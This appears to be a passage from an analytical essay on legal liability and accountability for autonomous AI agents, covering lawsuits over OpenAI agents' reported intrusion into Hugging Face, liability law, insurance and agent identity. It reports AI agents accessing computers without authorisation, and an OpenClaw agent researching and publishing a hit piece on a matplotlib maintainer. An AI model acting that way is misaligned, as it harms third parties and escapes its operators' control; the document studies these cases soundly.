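Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a claimant to treat the breach of another law as an unfair business practice. LASST alleges a breach of the state's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. The statute applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone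 else to.

Proving knowledge may be the hardest part of LASST's case. LASST alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A court may well doubt that software can know things in the legal sense. LASST would then have to prove what people at OpenAI knew or deliberately avoided finding out. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but the section cannot help here because it restricts defences, and knowledge is part of what the claimant must prove.

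LASST must also show that it suffered a loss itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the intrusion. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss under the same law, allowing a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because it had spent staff time responding to one of Aetna's policies. A separate question is whether LASST's hours are also a harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff", as section 1714.46 requires.

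The group wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI to access computers knowingly and without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. It is not asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not give private claimants. The anti-hacking law already forbids such access, but a company that disobeys an injunction also risks punishment for contempt of court. Like the statute, the injunction might not cover an intrusion that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would lead the industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

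California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, in this case the safety of connected computers. He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties, and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

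In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta writes that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state's case depends on both statements, and they are compatible for the reason that decided the manhole case. OpenAI may have been unable to predict which company its agents would attack or how, but still have had good reason to expect an attack of some kind. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. He adds that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, each incident makes the next one harder to call unforeseeable, although the figure alone does not show how many came before July or how serious they were.

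OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a risky defence, because a problem the whole industry knows about is foreseeable. No court had ruled on the state's claims by 17 November, and OpenAI had not yet responded in court, as far as the coverage summarised in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) shows.

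Lawyers disagreed about such claims before anyone had filed them. In August, MLex (2026) quoted Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, who called it a "stretch" to apply consumer-protection law to an internal test that did not affect consumers directly. He also doubted that the intrusion was a good test of nuisance law, because the damage beyond Hugging Face's own investigation and repairs was not obviously significant. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied in effect that these laws are most flexible when a state attorney general uses them, and need not depend on injury to a particular consumer. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance claim over lead paint in Californian homes. But lead paint had poisoned large numbers of children, while Hugging Face's policy manager said that the agents had read no datasets,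 models or other user records.

Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents broke into, is not a claimant in either lawsuit, so nobody in them is asking OpenAI to compensate it. Whitmer said that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action, for what he called "structural reasons".

Other claimants have asked for something closer to a cap. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, which would be a conditional limit. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups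 sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This demand goes further than the argument from accountability, since it would stop work on new models whether or not anyone ran them as autonomous agents. The groups' case also rests on danger and lack of control, like Mitchell and colleagues' case, so it would be no weaker if all five companies promised to pay for any harm.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

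The European Union has gone further than California towards liability without fault, but only for some harms. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data if a defect in its product caused the harm, whether or not it was careless.

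The directive requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Matthias, by contrast, treated a machine's ability to learn as the reason for not holding its maker responsible.

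The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that no scientific or technical knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The developer of an agent that behaved unexpectedly may try it. A good reply would be that the defect was the agent's freedom to do dangerous things, which the developer knew about, rather than the particular thing it did.

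The directive's larger gaps are in who can claim, for what and against whom. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, or property and data used only for professional purposes. The hospital's patient could claim for the worsened illness, but the gym customer could not for the lost place. The directive also mostly excludes operators, unless they substantially modify the product, and it excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

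In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims under national law, including claims against operators. If a claimant had shown that a defendant broke a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless operator therefore depend on the law of each member state. The directive would not have helped with claims against a careful operator, because it required fault.

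English law relies more on negligence. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a non-binding draft statement about AI harms. The taskforce's view was that AI has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, and that existing rules can deal with most cases based on what the people involved did. Under this approach, people who use AI carelessly can expect to pay damages, but someone harmed by a careful operator's AI may have no claim unless a contract or product liability provides one.

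### What payment leaves undone

Civil liability is a poor substitute for criminal law if the victim wants punishment. Serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Criminal law treats a person who uses an innocent helper as the offender, so someone who deliberately sends an agent to break into a bank is as guilty as someone who sends a child to steal. Prosecution is harder when nobody wanted the crime. If a human had exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system to throw out another customer, prosecutors could have considered a hacking charge. But Andrew's agent did it without his knowing beforehand, so they would have had trouble charging him, and they could not charge the agent.

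Legislatures can create crimes that do not require fault, but these usually carry minor penalties. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rats in a company warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. He was fined $250. Legislatures could create a similar offence for executives whose AI agents break into computers, but long prison sentences for it would punish people who may have done nothing wrong, which was the problem with General Yamashita's execution.

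Proof is an obstacle for civil claims too. An agent may combine one firm's model with a second firm's software, an operator's instructions and tools from several websites. The hospital's patient would have to find out which of these caused the lost place, using records that the defendants hold, if they kept them. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the patient must still show what caused the harm. The new EU directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Section 1714.46 contains nothing similar. A claimant must also know whom to sue and find a defendant able to pay.

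Rules that make it easier for victims to get compensation can also make firms less likely to explain what went wrong. In a negligence trial, the court examines what the defendant's staff knew and why they acted as they did. Under strict liability, these questions are mostly irrelevant, so a firm can admit that its agent caused the loss and pay without explaining further. Most civil cases also settle, often confidentially and without an admission.

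California is seeking, in large part, an explanation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. In August it published a technical report on the intrusion, the same day that METR, a research non-profit, published an independent one. The public has therefore received a good deal of explanation before anyone has been compensated. However, OpenAI chose what to put in its own report, whereas an attorney general can demand answers. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is a forum that can question the company even when no victim has a loss worth suing over.

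### A price on autonomy

If the law makes operators pay for every harm their agents cause, autonomy becomes more expensive but remains legal. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), distinguishing the care people take each time they do something from how often they do it. A driver can reduce the risk of an accident by driving more slowly or by driving less. Courts in negligence cases mainly judge care, because they can assess whether a driver was speeding far more easily than whether the trip was worth making.

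Suppose a firm can hand bookings to an agent in batches of a thousand. The first batch saves it $900, the second $700, the third $500, the fourth $300 and the fifth $100, because the firm automates the most useful work first. Without precautions, each batch causes other people an average of $600 of harm. Precautions costing $200 a batch reduce this to $250, so a court would expect a reasonable firm to take them.

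Let *b* be the saving from another batch, *c* the cost of precautions and *h* the harm that remains despite them. Under negligence, a careful firm pays for its precautions but not for the remaining harm, so it runs a batch whenever *b* is greater than *c*, and runs four in total. Under strict liability it pays for both, so it runs a batch only if *b* is greater than *c* + *h*, or $450, and runs three. The fourth batch saves the firm $300 but costs $450 including the victims' losses, so society is better off without it.

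The same calculation applies to supervision. If a human check on every booking cost $300 a batch and reduced the remaining harm from $250 to $50, the firm would be spending $300 to save $200, so it would leave the agent unsupervised. Suppose instead that the agent schedules surgery, and that a batch causes $1,000 of harm even with the other precautions, which the check would reduce to $150. An unsupervised batch would cost the firm $1,200, more than any batch saves. A supervised one would cost $650, so the firm would keep the check and run only two batches. The firm chooses less autonomy where mistakes are expensive, and none where the harm outweighs every benefit, without anyone having to decide how autonomous agents may be in general.

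Shavell's result has limits even in theory. It applies most clearly to accidents between strangers in which only the injurer can reduce the risk, but often the victim can reduce it too. A booking company that could count on full compensation would have less reason to add the missing permission check. The law can refuse compensation to careless victims, but Shavell showed that no liability rule leads both sides to choose the right amounts of care and activity. Strict liability can also discourage useful work when the firm pays for all the harm but strangers enjoy much of the benefit, as with a diagnostic system for places that have no pathologist.

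The amount the firm expects to pay also has to roughly match the harm, and it will be too low if few victims claim. Suppose victims claim for only one dollar in every five of harm from bookings. The firm then expects to pay $120 a batch without precautions and $50 with them. Precautions would cost $200 and save it only $70, so it drops them and runs four batches. These save the firm $2,400 but cause $2,400 of harm, most of which the victims bear, so banning the agent would leave society no worse off.

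## Insurance and defendants who cannot pay

Liability also gives people too little reason to limit an AI agent's autonomy when they couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if they are too poor to pay what a court would award, or too hard to reach to be made to pay. AI agents may make such defendants more common, because a small firm or an individual can run an agent that could do far more damage than they could pay for.

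### Why a firm with little money takes too little care

Suppose a firm worth $10 million runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year. A precaution costing $0.3 million a year would remove the risk, so society would be $0.7 million a year better off if the firm took it. But the firm cannot lose more than the $10 million it has, so it expects to pay only $0.1 million a year in damages. The precaution costs three times what it would save the firm, so the firm does not take it. If the accident happens, the firm goes bankrupt and $90 million of the harm to its victims goes uncompensated.

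*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the general rule. Under strict liability, a firm's expected payment is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. In the example, the precaution would be worth its price only to a firm with more than $30 million in assets. A judgment-proof firm may also run an agent that nobody should run. If the agent earned $0.2 million a year, that would not cover the cost of making it safe, but the firm would still profit from running it unsafely.

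Strict liability is better than negligence at limiting how much firms use agents, but it can be worse at making poor firms careful. Suppose the only available precaution costs $80,000 and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it reduces the firm's expected payment from $100,000 to $50,000, so it isn't worth buying. Under negligence, it frees the firm from liability and saves the full $100,000, so the firm buys it.

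A firm like this has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost $1 million a year if the insurer charged only what it expected to pay out, and $900,000 of that would pay for losses the firm could otherwise leave to its victims.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A government could require the firm to insure itself for the full $100 million before running the agent, or allow only firms with enough assets to cover that amount to run it. The table gives the firm's expected yearly cost under each rule, assuming fair premiums and the original precaution.

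| Rule | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can check the precaution | $1 million | $0.3 million | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer cannot check | $1 million | $1.3 million | No |
| Minimum assets of $100 million | $1 million | $0.3 million | Yes, but the $10 million firm may not take part |

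Insurance solves the problem if the insurer can see how careful a firm is, because it can then charge careless firms more. Otherwise the insurer has to charge every firm as if it were careless, and a firm gains nothing by taking care. Shavell's example is an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The company might neglect staff training that its insurer cannot assess, whereas without insurance it would at least have its own $200 million to lose. An insurer of AI agents could easily confirm that a firm's software asks an employee to approve each payment, but would find it much harder to confirm that the employee reads the requests.

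*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that a minimum-assets rule can be better than insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because the rule does not weaken the incentive to be careful. But the rule excludes people for being poor, even if their work would do more good than harm. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is therefore always lower than the full harm. In the example, a minimum slightly above $30 million would be enough to make firms take the precaution. Insurance excludes fewer people, since a firm needs only enough money for the premium.

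Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed one assumption in this model, so that care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. They found that it can then be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. Backups and spending limits are care of this kind, because they reduce the harm an agent's mistakes cause rather than the number of mistakes. The result could justify banning poor operators from running a dangerous agent, but a rich firm could still run the same one. It therefore supports a limit on autonomy that depends on the operator's wealth, not a ceiling for all operators.

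### What insurers need to know

Insurers can charge a fair premium only if they know roughly how often agents cause harm. If each insured firm has a 1 per cent chance of making a claim in a year, an insurer with 100 such firms will receive about one claim a year, and will need many years to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent one. But developers often replace their models within months, and an old model's record may be a poor guide to how often its successor will cause harm.

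Losses also need to be mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the one in the example. It collects $1 billion a year in premiums and expects ten claims of $100 million each. If the accidents are independent, fewer than one year in 500 will bring more than 20 claims, so an insurer that can pay $2 billion is fairly safe. But if all 1,000 firms use the same model and any failure hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $100 billion in the other. The average loss is still $1 billion a year, but hardly any insurer could pay $100 billion at once.

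### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most fully developed example of a machine that nobody supervises but whose accidents somebody must pay for. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to property. Nobody has to prove that a person was careless or that the car was defective. A car counts as driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it.

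After paying the victim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle who was at fault. An insurer may refuse to compensate an owner who was hurt after making forbidden changes to the car's software. It must still pay a stranger injured by the same car, though it may be able to recover that money from the owner. Motor insurance is compulsory in the UK, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers.

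The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a party who can be asked for an explanation, the "authorised self-driving entity". Every authorised vehicle must always have one, a firm with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe enough to drive itself. The firm must be competent, of good repute and of good financial standing, and a public register will name it, according to the law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. With some exceptions, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The Act also includes a procedure for cases where the responsible firm no longer exists.

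These rules are still largely untested. Almost none of the 2024 Act was in force in August 2025 (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*). The government opened a permit scheme for driverless taxis in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it and still needed a human in each car (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

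The United States has much more experience with driverless cars. In September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo published figures for 271 million driverless miles. It said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies about 185 crashes instead of roughly 1,025, close to the ratio in the earlier example of 20 injuries against 100.

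Waymo has an interest in these figures, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That study covered only about 50 million miles, and Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The exact reduction is uncertain, but insurers have enough evidence to price the risk.

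Insurers have nothing comparable for general-purpose agents. A car does one job, which they can measure in miles. There is no equivalent unit for an agent that both books appointments and edits a company's accounts, and there are few records of how often human assistants cause harm in the same work. Operators can also give an agent new instructions and tools after it has passed a test. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court may be able to infer fault simply because a driverless car ran a red light. Most of an agent's work is not governed by rules that clear.

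Harm from AI agents also differs from harm from car crashes. A crash usually injures a few people, and crashes on different roads are mostly independent, although a bad software update could affect a whole fleet. An agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts, and many firms' agents may make the same mistake because they run on the same few models. The 2018 Act covers only death, injury and damaged property, but people may lose money, data or a place in a queue because of an agent's mistakes.

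### Insurance for agents in late 2026

Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered losses involving AI because they did not mention it. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers became uneasy about it because a single AI error can lead to thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly adjusted AI inspection system on a production line can pass a whole faulty batch before anyone notices.

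In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. The definition does not mention autonomy, so it includes both an unsupervised agent that produces text and an assistant whose every sentence a human checks.

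It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). But most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were including it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

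Insurers that cover hacking and other computer failures have been more willing to include AI. They have mostly clarified how existing policies apply to it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE, for example, says that its cyber policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But most policies are written for security breaches, and an agent may cause a loss using access that its operator deliberately gave it. If a firm let an agent into its network to repair weaknesses, and the agent exploited one and exposed customers' data, there would be no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

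Some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that affect many firms, and for costly decisions by agents that are working as designed. The second exclusion would matter more for accountability, because the harm from such decisions is among the hardest to blame on anyone. If the operator has little money and its policy doesn't cover that harm, the victim may find nobody able to pay.

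Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies specifically for AI, covering risks such as false output or a model that performs worse than promised. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a startup, Harbor, that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and cover the risk that remains. This would help with the problem of observing care, since the insurer would do some of the supervision itself. But the $10 million Harbor has raised would cover only a tenth of the cost of the accident in the earlier example, so it would need larger insurers to back it for risks of that size.

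Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has developed AIUC-1, a standard for agents that combines safeguards with outside audits and testing, and the company links certification to insurance. An audit gives the insurer some evidence that the operator has taken care, but it covers the agent only as it was when the auditors examined it. The certificate's value therefore depends on how often auditors re-examine the agent and whether the operator has changed anything since the last audit.

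In Utah, the company Doctronic reportedly obtained malpractice insurance for an AI system that renews prescriptions, on terms that hold the system to the same standard as a doctor. But this work is unusually well suited to insurance, because it involves a limited list of medicines and insurers have long experience of the mistakes doctors make with them.

### Harms too large to insure

Even a large developer is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. An agent that helped someone release a dangerous virus, or disabled a country's payment system, could cause greater losses than its developer and insurers could pay together. The developer would then have the same poor incentives as the $10 million firm.

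In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using smaller accidents to correct this. If a developer caused harm it could pay for, and the harm came from the same kind of risk as a possible catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages beyond the victim's loss. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of a near miss that does $10 million of harm, and a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion. A catastrophe would leave $95 billion of harm unpaid, which averages $9.5 million a year. Near misses occur once in 100 years on average, so a court would need to add $950 million to the damages for each one. The developer could pay that, and would then face the full expected cost of its risks.

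The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. The right addition is $95 million if the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, but $9.5 billion, more than the developer has, if the chance is 0.1 per cent. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for conduct such as malice or recklessness. The addition in this example is 95 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional.

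Insurance might not help a smaller developer pay such an award. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) describes a new standard form that excludes punitive damages from general policies. Weil would combine his proposal with compulsory insurance, but legislators would have to make sure the insurance covered these awards.

The scheme also depends on near misses leading to lawsuits. The break-in at Hugging Face might be a good candidate for punitive damages, but a court can add them to the company's compensation only if the company sues. The scheme would not apply to a catastrophe that came without any earlier accident.

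The nuclear industry instead shares the cost of a large accident among its operators. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress first passed in 1957, the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. This raises the total to roughly $16 billion and gives every operator a reason to care how safely the others work. The leading AI developers could share costs in a similar way, which would at least make each take notice of the others' accidents.

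However, the Act limits the industry's liability to that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses, so operators don't pay for the risk of the worst accidents. Japan set no limit on liability, but the operator of the Fukushima plant still needed help from the state after the 2011 accident. Compensation rose above 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times the cover that the law required for a plant. A pool for AI would also be harder to organise, because anyone can copy a model whose developer has released it for download, whereas regulators know where every reactor is.

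### Whether insurers set a limit on autonomy

If the law requires insurance and no insurer will sell it, the agent is in effect banned. The market, rather than the government, would then set a kind of limit on autonomy. This limit would be flexible, since insurers might cover an agent they had refused a year earlier once they had more data.

Refusing cover does not make agents less autonomous where insurance is voluntary, as it is for most uses of agents. An operator whose policy excludes AI can run the same agent as before, and a judgment-proof operator may barely notice the change. The victim has more to lose, because there is now no insurer to claim from. Exclusions can therefore create the problem raised in the argument from accountability, that no answerable party can pay.

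Even if insurance were compulsory, the limit insurers set would not closely match an agent's autonomy. An insurer may refuse cover because it has too little data, because too many customers rely on one model or because the possible harm is too large. None of these reasons depends directly on whether a human reviews the agent's actions. Insurers might readily cover an unsupervised agent that schedules haircuts but all refuse to cover a closely supervised one that designs viruses. If a government relied on insurers, the limit could also change for reasons unrelated to the agents' safety. For example, insurers might be less willing to take on risk after heavy losses from hurricanes.

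Compensation becomes less effective as the harm grows. If a catastrophe killed a million people and courts valued each life at $1 million, damages for the deaths alone would be $1 trillion. A government could pay some of it, but much of the money would come from taxpayers who had also suffered. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts and the banks, there might be no way to pay, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate. The prospect of liability can still make a developer more careful, but damages beyond what the developer could lose give it no further reason to take care.

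If answering for a harm means paying for it, the argument's second premise is true for harms on this scale, but because of their size. A human who caused the same catastrophe using ordinary software would be no more able to pay. Governments therefore have to rely more on prevention. Shavell suggests criminal penalties, which can deter people who have little money to lose, and safety rules that apply before an accident. A safety rule could require human approval for particular actions, such as ordering genetic material, or forbid an agent from performing them. It would work only as well as regulators understood the danger, and firms that obeyed it would still not pay for the remaining risk.

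## Tracing an agent to the person behind it

A victim cannot sue anyone, or claim on anyone's insurance, without knowing whose agent did the harm. In the gym and Hugging Face cases, the operator soon became known. But when an agent attacked a volunteer programmer's reputation in February 2026, he could not tell who was running the agent.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, is one of the volunteers who maintain it. He had found a way to make one part of it slightly faster, and he described the task on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and left it for a beginner to practise on. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun then submitted code for the task, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes.

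The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh rejected the code because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and an agent would gain nothing from a task meant for teaching. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It linked to the post under the rejected code, adding, "Judge the code, not the coder." It later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

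In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the affair, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented, and withdrew the article. Meanwhile, the maintainers decided that the faster code was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who had written it.

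Outsiders couldn't rule out that MJ Rathbun was a human pretending to be an AI, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out. The account's activity log gave Shambaugh some evidence against this, though nothing in it led to the name of a person. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours after starting. A person could have guided it for part of that time, but hardly for all of it.

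By Shambaugh's count, the operator came forward after six days, but only anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, answer comments and write a blog about its work. When it reported a comment to them, they usually told it to reply without asking them. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it, "you should act more professional".

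The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for those six days. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, their apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to champion free speech and not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had written it or prompted it by hand.

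If the operator is telling the truth, the agent was unsupervised and did something the operator had not foreseen, but the operator had still set it up, read its reports and could switch it off. The agent's account posted a comment arguing that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But the account stopped posting after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The operator also seems to have been at fault for telling an agent with combative instructions to answer strangers without asking first, and for keeping it running after it attacked one of them.

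Shambaugh did not know who operated the agent. The operator would have been just as hard to find if they had written the whole attack themselves and posted it from the same account, so the agent's autonomy was not the obstacle. In Weiss's interview with him, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said tracing the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to Google, and perhaps more after that. He also doubted that the post was libellous, because its false statements did not seriously damage him. Without a legal claim, he might not have obtained even the first subpoena.

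### Whether some arrangements make accountability impossible

Nguyen and colleagues use this incident in *No One to Blame* to argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They compiled a list of conditions that do this from 15 academic papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals. Thirteen of the professionals had a technical perspective, seven a legal one, and seven a mix of social and technical. The researchers then turned the list into 20 questions, including whether a specific person answers for harm and whether human oversight can keep up with the system.

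They applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. They found no evidence of the other three, which were people deferring to the system's judgement, people claiming it was too complex to govern, and the pursuit of profit crowding out accountability.

The score is less alarming than it sounds. Three of the 17 conditions are that the AI system cannot be sued, is not a natural person and cannot learn from punishment. These are also true of an agent run by a well-known, fully insured hospital. Another condition is that the person formally responsible cannot intervene. Nguyen and colleagues base this partly on OpenClaw's lack of a central off switch, but MJ Rathbun's operator could stop that agent. They also count the software licence's disclaimer of liability, which may bind people who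 use the software, but Shambaugh never agreed to it. They acknowledge that they tested only one system, which they consider the most autonomous publicly documented, and that this may partly explain the high score.

They are more persuasive about what observers could see. A fake social media account usually hides its operator behind an invented human identity. In this case, they argue, the identity came largely from OpenClaw's default settings, which include the line "You're becoming someone," addressed to the agent. The agent was therefore the only visible party, and some observers treated it as the author of its own grievance. Shambaugh could tell from its profile that it was an agent, but this did not help him find the operator.

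The claim that accountability is unachievable depends on the arrangement staying fixed. Nguyen and colleagues write that no effort within "a persisting configuration" can succeed, and that the depth of change required varies. This is true, but it is a much weaker claim than "regardless of effort" suggests. In a country without number plates, the victim of a hit-and-run may have no way to trace the driver, however hard they try, but the government can introduce number plates.

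Nguyen and colleagues place most of their conditions in a middle range, where new rules or incentives could restore accountability, though powerful firms might resist them. They call accountability impossible only when the party expected to answer lacks the necessary capacities, as an AI system does. Even then, they suggest either making humans liable regardless of fault or restricting deployment. Only restricting deployment could amount to a limit on autonomy. Their study therefore gives some support to the second premise of the argument from accountability, as a description of how people run agents today, but it counts against the third premise, that only reducing autonomy can help.

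### How an agent could carry an identity

One way to make agents traceable is to give them an identity that leads back to their operators. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding, which means checking who a person or firm is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. No system yet does this across the internet, but existing proposals suggest how one could work.

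1. The operator registers by proving their identity to a registrar, which might be a bank, a technology company or a public body.
2. The registrar issues a digital credential that ties the agent to the operator and states what the agent may do and when the credential expires.
3. The agent's software signs each request with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the request came from a holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it.
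4. If the agent passes part of its task to a second agent, it adds a signed statement of what it has delegated. The second agent receives no more authority than the first one had.
5. The website or other service checks the signatures and permissions, refuses requests that fail, and keeps a log of the rest.
6. If an agent causes harm, the victim can ask a court to order the registrar to name the operator. The registrar can also revoke the credential, so that services stop accepting it.

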